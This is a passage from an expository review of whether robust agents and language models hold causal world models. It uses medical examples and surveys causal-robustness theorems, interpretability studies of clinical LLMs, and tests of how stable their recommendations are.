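Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what must be true of an agent that copes with every change of this kind. Their decision task has a set of environment variables that influence one another according to a causal graph. The agent observes some of these variables and chooses an action. The utility is a number that scores the result, which in the ward example is the negative of the harm.

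A distributional shift is a change in the process that generates the variables. Richens and Everitt model shifts as interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, such as "set every fever to absent" or "raise every temperature by one degree". A mixture applies several such interventions, each with a given probability. The agent knows which shift has happened and must choose a policy for it without further training.

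Regret measures how much worse the agent does than it could have done. For a shift σ,

regret(σ) = expected utility of the best policy under σ − expected utility of the agent's policy under σ

The fever-only policy has a regret of 3.4 points per patient on the paracetamol ward, because it causes 4.0 points of harm and the best policy would cause only 0.6. An agent satisfies a regret bound δ if its regret is at most δ under every shift in the set.

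Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent satisfies such a bound for all mixtures of local interventions, its policy encodes an approximate causal model of the environment. Someone who knew only how the agent would act under each shift and the utility of each result could work out which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If δ is zero, the reconstructed model is exact. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some of the weaker causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts.

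Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures certain diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

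### Working out the model from the choices

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. It considers an agent with zero regret and an observer who knows the harm points but not how common infection is. The observer wants to learn P(infection | do(no fever)), the probability of infection once someone has suppressed the fevers.

The observer describes a patient who comes from the paracetamol ward with probability q, and otherwise from a ward where nobody has an infection or a fever. If q is 1, the agent treats the patient. If q is 0, it doesn't. Somewhere in between it switches. Treatment becomes worthwhile when the probability of infection, r, is high enough that 10r exceeds 1 − r, which happens at r = 1/11. If the observer finds that the agent switches at q = 0.227, then

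0.227 × P(infection | do(no fever)) = 1/11

and the probability must be 0.4. The agent never stated this number, but its choices depend on it.

Next the observer repeats the exercise with wards where every patient has an induced fever. If the answer is again 0.4, changing the fever doesn't change the infection, so the graph has no arrow from fever to infection. If the answer is different, the graph has that arrow. In larger problems, Richens and Everitt work backwards from the utility to its direct causes, then to the causes of those, until they have recovered everything upstream.

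### How far the theorem applies to treatment

The theorem covers "almost all" environments, except finely tuned ones where a variable's effects on expected utility cancel out. It also requires that the best policy depends on the environment. If one action is best under all conditions, an agent can always take it without knowing anything about causes.

A more serious restriction for medicine is that the agent's action must not change any environment variable that then affects the utility. Predicting a label satisfies this, but giving a drug normally does not, because the drug works by changing the patient's body. The antibiotic example satisfies the restriction only because its harm points already include the antibiotic's effects. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result for actions that change the environment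 in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, requires optimal policies and assumes that the action's direct effects are already known, although in medicine the direct effect of a drug is often uncertain.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required good performance only on average, not in every case. If an agent sees the full state of its environment, low average regret over a suitable family of tasks is enough to recover approximate probabilities for interventions. If it sees only part, as a doctor does, it must still distinguish between histories that predict clearly different results. Even perfect performance on these tasks doesn't determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to the same individual under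 a different action. An agent can therefore give excellent advice about paracetamol without knowing whether a particular child who wheezed would have done so without it.

Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. A model could do very well on a benchmark of typical patients and still treat two different conditions as one, if no case in the benchmark depends on the difference.

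### What follows for language models

The theorem assumes an agent that is robust under a very large set of shifts. Nobody has shown that any LLM is this robust, so the theorem doesn't show that LLMs have a causal model of the patient.

The theorem implies that a system without an approximately correct causal model must exceed the regret bound on at least one of the shifts. This gives critics of LLMs only limited support, because the theorem doesn't establish which shift that is or how often hospitals would encounter it. The shifts also include contrived ones, such as the lottery between wards in the proof, and a system that failed only on those could still be safe to use.

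Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. The ward's records don't determine the direction of causation, but textbooks state it, so an LLM could choose the drug-aware policy without ever having seen data from a paracetamol ward.

Even if an LLM were perfectly robust, the critics could still ask whether it represents patient information internally and uses it to answer. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the term "world model" in the paper's title is misleading, because the theorem concerns behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent consults such a model when it decides. The post compares this with a classic result in economics, that an observer can work out a utility function from the bets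 of a sufficiently consistent gambler, even if the gambler never computed one. The theorem bears directly on only one of the four properties, the correct response to causal changes. Answering the critics' question requires other evidence.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can perform almost perfectly under familiar conditions and still fail the kind of test that the theorem describes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* using taxi routes in Manhattan, where they could compare the network's behaviour with the real street map. They wrote each route as a sequence of directions, such as north, east, east, and trained networks of the type used in LLMs to predict the next direction.

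One network was trained on shortest routes through a city. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, it produced valid routes 99% of the time and the shortest possible routes 97% of the time. A probe identified the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time. By these measures, the network seemed to represent the city's street layout accurately.

The researchers then added detours by giving each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, which forced the network to find its way from a new position. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance at each turn, it fell below 10%. Routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so at the 1% setting about a third of journeys would have included a detour. About a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

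Vafa and colleagues traced the problem to the network's incoherent map of the streets. Two drivers at the same corner with the same destination can take the same turns, however they got there. The network often treated the two cases differently, scoring 0.10 on a test of this consistency, on which a true map scores 1. The maps that the researchers reconstructed from their networks' routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

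A network trained on random walks through the city did much better. Its routes stayed valid 97% of the time even when half of all turns were detours, although it scored only 0.50 on the corner test. A network can therefore handle a particular kind of disruption without a fully coherent model, and the variety of its training data makes a large difference.

Hospital records probably resemble the shortest routes more than the random walks, because doctors choose treatments for good reasons and seldom try the alternatives. This is some reason to expect a medical model trained mainly on records to be fragile. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, whose training text is far more varied. Vafa and colleagues tested LLMs on puzzles about seating arrangements and found a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on the equivalent of the corner test. But GPT-4 is now several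 generations old, and results from its time are weak evidence about current models.

### When prediction is enough

Many useful decisions don't require a causal model of the patient. A hospital planning next week's nursing rota only needs an accurate forecast of admissions, because the rota doesn't affect who falls ill. A doctor telling a family what to expect under the present treatment also needs only a prediction. The fever-only policy is as good as any other on the ordinary ward, but it becomes dangerous when conditions change and nobody notices that the change matters.

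Whether an agent needs a world model also depends on how many steps its goals take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reach many different multi-step goals in an unchanging environment must have learned a world model. An agent whose goals all depend on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one, because it can pick the action most likely to work without knowing how likely that is. Choosing a painkiller for tonight is close to this case, unlike adjusting a patient's heart drugs over several months. Someone still has to know which painkiller works better. This is causal knowledge, but much less than a model of the patient.

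For longer plans, Richens and colleagues bounded how inaccurate the agent's world model can be:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, n is the number of successive goals the agent can handle, and δ is its shortfall compared with the best possible agent. Suppose δ is 0.1, meaning the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one. If P is 0.5 and n is 3, the error in the estimate of P could be as large as 0.53, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. If n rises to 51, the error is at most 0.11. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at n = 51 could still be 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore manage long treatments well while knowing almost nothing about a rare drug reaction.

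The result also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds in medicine, because clinicians do not see a patient's complete state and a patient who dies cannot return to an earlier one.

Another objection is that medicine has always used drugs that nobody fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. This is a reason not to require knowledge of mechanisms, but a causal model doesn't need to include them. It can have a single arrow from aspirin to pain relief, based on trials, which is enough to predict the effect of giving aspirin to a patient like those in the trials.

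The mechanism matters when a patient differs at one of the steps between treatment and effect. Codeine relieves pain mainly because the liver turns part of it into morphine, and some people lack a working version of the enzyme that does this. A system with only the information that codeine relieves pain will recommend it to them too.

### Do clinicians use causal models?

Experienced clinicians often recognise a disease at a glance, which looks like pattern matching. If they are reliable without reasoning about causes, it seems unfair to demand such reasoning from an LLM.

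In *Causal Reasoning in Medicine*, Kuipers and Kassirer (1984) explored the hypothesis that a physician has a "causal model" of the patient. They asked doctors and students to think aloud about a patient with nephrotic syndrome, a disorder in which the kidneys leak protein into the urine, leaving too little in the blood. Fluid then moves from the blood into the tissues, and the kidneys respond to the lower blood volume by retaining salt, and water with it. This usually makes the face and legs swell. This patient had no swelling because they had chosen a low-salt diet, which left the kidneys little salt to retain.

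The other findings still made the diagnosis clear, so a doctor could have reached it by recognising the pattern. But the causal chain explains why the swelling was missing and predicts that it would develop if the patient went back to salty food. A doctor who knew only the usual list of findings would have no reason to give dietary advice.

Kuipers and Kassirer's paper analyses the transcript of only one subject, a second-year resident, so it can't establish how doctors in general think. They also found limits to the causal knowledge, since subjects at every level of experience gave very weak explanations of the pressures that move fluid in and out of the blood, even when they used the concepts correctly.

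Some researchers suggest that experts have "compiled" their knowledge, so that a long chain of inference shrinks to a single association. Later researchers developed a similar idea called encapsulation. *How expertise develops in medicine* (2007) describes how students take isolated signs and try to connect each one to the physiology they have learned, which is slow and error-prone. With experience, doctors bundle the details into broader clinical concepts and build illness scripts, which are mental outlines of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what signs and symptoms follow.

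One sign of this change is that people midway through their training remember more of a case than either beginners or experts. *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) found that this advantage disappeared when participants had limited time to read the case. Experts apparently process less of the detail because they don't need it.

Researchers disagree about whether the causal knowledge remains available beneath clinical knowledge. Monajemi (2014), in *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, contrasts the encapsulation theory with a "two-worlds" view, on which biomedical and clinical knowledge are largely separate. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, supported encapsulation. They asked people to think aloud about a case and explain it afterwards, and found that experts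 had deeper biomedical knowledge than novices or intermediates. An explanation given afterwards shows that a doctor has the knowledge, but not that the doctor used it to reach the diagnosis. Similarly, a successful probe of an LLM shows that the model encodes some information, but not that it uses that information to produce its answer.

Clinicians appear to reason less well about unfamiliar cases. Patel, Arocha and Groen (1987), in *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization In Diagnostic Explanation*, gave cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons cases from inside and outside their fields. The specialists interpreted each case through the parts they found familiar. They either ignored the unfamiliar parts or explained them by reasoning backwards from a hypothesis to the findings. In other work, Patel and Groen found that physicians who got the diagnosis wrong typically mixed forward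 and backward reasoning, while the explanations of those who got it right fitted a chain of causal rules running forward from the facts of the case.

Doctors therefore don't satisfy the theorem's regret bound across all distributional shifts either. They are reliable over a limited range of patients, partly by recognising patterns, and they can sometimes reason about causes when a pattern doesn't fit. They refer other patients to colleagues, as when a cardiologist who can't explain a rash sends the patient to a dermatologist. This protects the patient only if the cardiologist realises the case is unfamiliar.

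## What do language models represent about a patient internally?

Researchers need access to an LLM's activations to look for a patient model inside it, but companies keep the inner workings of their strongest models private. Most of the medical evidence therefore comes from open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards. An important exception is Anthropic's study of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

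### Reading activations and changing them

To probe for warfarin use, researchers run a model on several hundred cases, some about patients who take the drug and some about patients who don't. They save the activations h from one layer and choose a weight for each number in h, so that

P(takes warfarin | h) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the patients on warfarin and low for the others. Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then score the probe on cases it hasn't seen, usually by its AUC (often written AUROC).

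A probe can score highly without revealing much about what a model represents. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Llama models with 8 billion parameters to distinguish drug groups with opposite effects, such as stimulants and depressants of the nervous system. Probes that used the summed activations of all the tokens in a group's name were almost perfect at every layer. They were just as good on the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the network has computed anything. The probes may therefore have needed only the different words in the groups' names to tell them apart.

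To test whether the models used this information, Khwaja and colleagues applied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They asked the models which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor, a drug that narrows blood vessels. They then changed the drug group in the question, so that the other compound became correct, and copied in the activations for the original group's name. The strongest effect averaged 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the original preference returns in full. The answers therefore depended on those activations, mostly in the early layers.

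Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v might be the average activations for patients on warfarin minus the average for everyone else, and α sets the strength. If the model recommends more head scans as α rises, it can respond to a warfarin signal. The signal may still have no effect at its normal strength, because a large α can produce activations that never occur without the intervention. Removing the signal is a better test of whether a particular answer depended on it.

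Removal is also an imperfect test, because a network may hold the same information in several places. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare an LLM to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for their successors on a shared table. If one group of jurors had stayed at home, others would have done their share of the work. So even if removing a signal has no effect, the model may still use that information through another route.

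A probe also finds only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down without a list of concepts to search for. This helps because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The SAE turns h into a much longer list of features, z, of which only a few are active at a time, and learns to rebuild h from them:

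h ≈ Wz + b

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the names can mislead. In Gemma 2, an open Google model from 2024, a public database labels one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports that the same feature responds to replacement heart valves in hospital notes.

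### A diagnosis that the model never wrote

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They had the model name one other symptom to ask about. Its top answer was visual disturbances, and its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that they hadn't mentioned in the prompt.

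The researchers traced how the model reached its answer by building an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others for a single prompt. They first trained a stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, deleted the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

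In the resulting graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure. These preeclampsia features then activate features for other signs of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a competing explanation for the pain, are also active.

The stand-in only approximates the real network, so a graph is a hypothesis about how that network works. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for the other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. In this case the model represented a diagnosis and used it to choose a question.

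The test provides less evidence about whether the model has a causal model of the patient. The links in an attribution graph represent causal effects between features inside the network. Preeclampsia raises the woman's blood pressure, but in the graph the blood pressure features activate the preeclampsia features. A network that had learned only that these words occur together could produce the same graph. The model also had to suggest a question rather than a treatment, so it never had to predict how an action would affect her.

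Another of their cases resembles that of the woman with the headache. A 35-year-old gets a headache at the gym that is much worse than her usual ones, and the model chooses to ask about neck stiffness. Features for sudden, severe headaches and for bleeding around the brain contribute to that choice. Training on text evidently didn't prevent this model from representing the dangerous explanation. But unlike the woman's message, this prompt included the warning signs and told the model to ask a question.

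The evidence is less clear in the case of a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue, breathlessness and ankles that swell by evening. Claude picked chest pain as the symptom to ask about. His swollen ankles and breathlessness contributed to active features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, also pushed towards "chest pain", but received only weak input from his symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain is in each, or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced the choice.

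Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of what the network was doing. The medical cases had textbook symptoms. Claude seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

Labelling by hand is one obstacle to studying more cases, but LLMs can now do much of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested automatic labelling on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The system found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. A medical case usually has many possible intermediate steps and no agreed list of them, so its labels would be harder to check.

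### Seventeen chapters of disease

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for medical representations in eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries from thousands of patients. Professional coders had given each summary diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing. The researchers sorted the summaries by main diagnosis into the 17 disease chapters of the ICD's ninth edition, such as circulatory or digestive disease.

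The single SAE features that best distinguished each chapter's summaries from the rest reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes that used all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the summaries still contained the discharge diagnosis, so a model could have identified the chapter from one line of text. But the features do respond to more than disease names. When the researchers entered only the name of a diagnosis, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of a chapter's ten best features became active in the Qwen models, compared with less than one on full summaries from a neighbouring chapter.

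The researchers then asked each model to choose the right chapter from 17 lettered options while steering it towards the correct one. In four of the five Qwen models, this raised the probability of the correct letter by 4 to 7 percentage points, from starting levels of 38% to 58%. Steering with the same strength in a random direction raised it less, as did steering in a direction that simply favoured the correct letter. In the six Gemma models, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and in two of them the gains could have been due to chance. When three of the models wrote a diagnosis in their own words, steering produced one or two more correct chapters per hundred patients. The effects are real but small, and someone has to know the right chapter in advance, perhaps from the hospital department.

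The remaining Qwen model, II-Medical-8B, separated the chapters more clearly in its activations than any other model did, but made little use of this information when answering. It gave the same letter for about 98% of the summaries and was right 6.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Steering more than doubled the probability of the correct letter, to 13.5%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether these activations predict which answers clinicians prefer. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 38 orthopaedic questions under three sets of instructions. A surgical resident and a medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which. They preferred the answer with the stronger orthopaedic signal 55.7% of the time, which is compatible with chance. In the quarter of comparisons with the largest difference in signal, they preferred it 76% of the time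 (38 of 50).

That rise may partly reflect how much the answers focused on orthopaedics. Under one set of instructions, the model played a specialist from another field, and the raters complained that it brought irrelevant blood diseases into orthopaedic cases. A signal that measures only an answer's focus on orthopaedics would detect this. When the researchers compared plain instructions with an orthopaedic role, the signal matched the raters' judgments only 48% of the time.

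A disease chapter is far coarser than a patient's state. The circulatory chapter of ICD-9 includes both bleeding around the brain and haemorrhoids. A model could place the woman with the headache in the correct chapter without representing how badly she is bleeding or what will happen if she stays at home.

### Ages, disease stages and drugs in larger models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked for finer information in five open models, including Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They gave the models short prompts about people of different ages, about stages of disease and about drugs, then mapped the activations so that similar ones lie close together.

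In Llama's internal maps, ages form a fairly smooth line with a sudden break between 17 and 18, which matches the legal boundary of adulthood better than any change in the body. Llama's disease stages don't run in order from healthy to dying. For Parkinson's disease, some late stages lie closer to perfect health than earlier stages do. In most of the five models, drugs group more by medical specialty than by how they act on the body, so two heart drugs with opposite effects could sit close together.

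A patient model would need to represent how far a disease has progressed and what a drug does, so these results somewhat support the critics. But this kind of map distorts distances when it flattens thousands of dimensions into two, so the activations may still encode the correct order of the stages along a direction the map doesn't show. Marinescu and colleagues also used bare descriptions of a stage, not full cases, and an LLM may represent a disease more precisely when it has a patient's details.

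### Sex and race

There is stronger evidence about how models use demographic information. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them female, although the true figure is about 76%. When the researchers copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into a single middle layer and amplified them, every invented patient became male, while the rest of the description changed little. Activations from the word "prostate" had a similar effect. Race was harder to change because the model stores it across more layers.

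Ahsan and Wallace studied how the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 represent a patient's race. They searched for the SAE feature that best distinguished the hospital notes of Black patients from those of white patients. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, but the best feature reached an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. They found similar associations in the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS.

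The researchers then strengthened this feature while the models assessed whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients classified as a risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the corresponding feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. Race never appeared in the models' written reasons. The direction of the effect is alarming, but its size doesn't show how much race influences ordinary answers, because the researchers strengthened the feature artificially.

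In a simple task, where the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, deleting the feature reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. A written instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. Deletion worked less well when the models had to assess real patient notes.

### Hazards that a probe detects and the answer misses

A model can also fail to flag a hazard that is detectable in its activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 vignettes and patient messages, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction, an emergency or a suicide risk. Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). But a probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

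The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. The other three changed Qwen's activations. The SAE method set 20 hazard-related features to the levels they have when the model detects a hazard. Activation patching and the "truthfulness" vector were nearly the same method, since both pushed activations at neighbouring layers from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones.

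| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling-8B, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| "Truthfulness" vector in Qwen, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

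Changing the medical concepts did no better than changing random ones. At ordinary strength, patching and the "truthfulness" vector caused as many missed hazards as they corrected. The best result still left 76% of missed hazards uncorrected, and it may be too favourable because the researchers tested the vector on the same cases they used to calculate it. The comparison also leaves out any false alarms that steering caused in harmless cases.

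The zero result for SAE features is weak evidence that steering can't work. Basu and colleagues had to train their own SAE on text from only 400 cases, and it may not have isolated the right features. About 1,455 of its features were active at a time, compared with 100 in the SAEs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used for Qwen. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also showed that steering a particular model too weakly leaves almost every answer unchanged, which can be mistaken for proof that the model doesn't use the signal. But *Interpretability without actionability* isn't the only paper to find steering ineffective. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that probes could detect medical errors in a Llama and a Qwen model, while adding a fixed direction failed to correct them.

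### Does a successful probe show that the model "knows"?

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. They calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, but the two measure different things. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while the model answered 281 (70%) correctly.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it counted "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as a missed hazard. With a better list of phrases, detection rose from 45% to 73%. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, for which a model might sensibly recommend something other than a doctor. Even so, missing 27% of hazards is far too many for safe triage.

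The way the researchers assembled the cases may also have helped the probe. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages about patients. A probe that detected only the source of the text would flag 92% of the hazardous cases and clear 73% of the harmless ones, for an AUROC of about 0.83, without representing any medicine. The actual probe did better, so it probably detected something about the content too. But it already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, so much of its success may come from vocabulary, as with the stimulants and depressants.

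The score may also reflect the physicians' knowledge rather than the LLM's. The probe learned from physicians' labels which activation patterns indicate a hazard, but the LLM was not trained on those labels. Similarly, a specialist can diagnose a disease from a nurse's accurate notes on the symptoms even if the nurse didn't recognise it.

The same objection applies to *MedProb* (2026), which tested models that read medical images. On questions about tissue samples, four general-purpose models answered 57% to 64% correctly, while probes on their activations reached 83% to 87%. Probes often scored higher on larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. *MedProb* concludes that the models contain knowledge they suppress when writing an answer, but its probes were trained on labelled examples of the task.

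Sometimes a model misses a diagnosis because its internal representation holds some of the information it needs, but not enough. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that missed nearly every collapsed lung in a set of images. Probes of these models detected the collapsed lungs with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, well above chance. A probe of a related model that did detect them reached 0.85.

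Queloz and Beckmann set a stricter standard for understanding than a successful probe. For them, a model understands something if it has sound internal mechanisms for it, if it reliably uses them in the right cases, and if they control its output. They also warn against treating one success as a sign of general understanding. A person who explains a disease well can usually predict its course too, but in an LLM separate mechanisms may handle the two tasks. By this standard, the preeclampsia case is good evidence of understanding on one prompt, and the hazard probe shows at most that the model contains the relevant information.

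For a hospital, whether a probe can warn of errors may matter more than the philosophical question. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. The probe would need to work better than simpler methods. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct, using 4,000 reworded versions of 500 questions. The probes beat two common measures of model uncertainty by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, but did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading off the probability of "yes".

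### Where the answer format has its effect

Researchers dispute how much of LLMs' poor performance in some triage tests comes from requiring them to answer with a single letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network the answer format makes a difference. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B on 60 cases. Each model answered each case twice from the same patient description, once by choosing from four lettered options and once in free text.

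The smallest model did better in free text, with 72% correct against 55%. The 12-billion-parameter model did 10 points worse in free text, and Qwen3 did about 7 points worse, though Qwen3's drop could be due to chance.

Probes on the activations for the patient's description identified emergencies with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token before a multiple-choice answer, the AUC fell to 0.87 in the smallest model, 0.84 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.53 in Qwen3, which is close to guessing. The medical features the researchers had identified were inactive at that token, and features that respond to the list of options dominated. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format probably matters when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

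This is plausible, but the probes don't establish it. The options come after the patient's description, and these networks process text from left to right, so the activations for the description must be the same in both formats. The emergency signal weakens before a free-text answer too, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the weakening alone can't explain why the formats produce different answers. In the smallest model, changing the features most closely associated with the format changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

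A simpler experiment explained more of the smallest model's errors. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, almost as high as in free text. With the letters in their original order, the model got 14 cases right only in free text. In all 14, its lettered answer was B, "see a doctor in a few weeks", for a patient who needed one within 48 hours.

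## Do recommendations stay the same when only irrelevant details change?

Shuffling the lettered answer options made a small model much better at triage, although the letters had nothing to do with the patient. Its recommendations were therefore not stable, and hospitals and patients introduce similar changes all the time. Patients vary in how calmly or anxiously they write, and hospital software varies in whether it lists the medication first or last.

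### Counting the answers that change

Researchers who use a perturbation test to measure stability have to justify their claim that the changed detail is irrelevant, and many disputes about these tests are over that claim.

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, use a version that counts only the harmful changes:

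negative flip rate = cases right before the change and wrong after it / cases right before the change

Both measures can show instability that doesn't appear in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. After an irrelevant change, 10 of its right answers become wrong and 8 of its wrong answers become right. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but its flip rate is 18% and its negative flip rate is 12.5% (10 of the 80 answers that were originally right).

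Some flips would happen without any change, because an LLM usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model recommends a head scan for the man on warfarin 90% of the time. If a tester runs the same text twice, the probability that the two answers differ is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Across 100 such cases, the tester would see about 18 flips after changing nothing. Now suppose that moving the medication list to the end of the case lowers the chance of a scan recommendation to 70%. The expected number of flips rises to 34, and only the excess over 18 is evidence that the move matters. Running each version three times and taking the majority answer makes the effect easier to see:

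| Expected flips per 100 cases (illustrative) | Same text twice | Medication list moved |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each version | 18 | 34 |
| Majority of three runs of each version | 5 | 23 |

Random changes in a model's recommendation are also a problem in practice, because a patient normally gets one answer, not the majority of three. But researchers can't distinguish these changes from sensitivity to wording unless they first measure how often the recommendation changes when the same prompt is repeated.

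### Adding "really" and "maybe"

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians as well as models. The cases came from Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and two collections of clinical vignettes. The researchers excluded cases where gender matters, such as pregnancies, then had GPT-4o rewrite each remaining case to swap or remove the patient's gender. For the Reddit posts and cancer messages, GPT-4o also wrote an emphatic version, with a few words like "really" and "very", and an uncertain version, with phrases like "I think" and "maybe".

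Five models and ten physicians answered three yes-or-no questions about the cases: whether the patient could manage at home, whether a clinician should see the patient in person, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. The researchers ran each model three times and used its majority answer.

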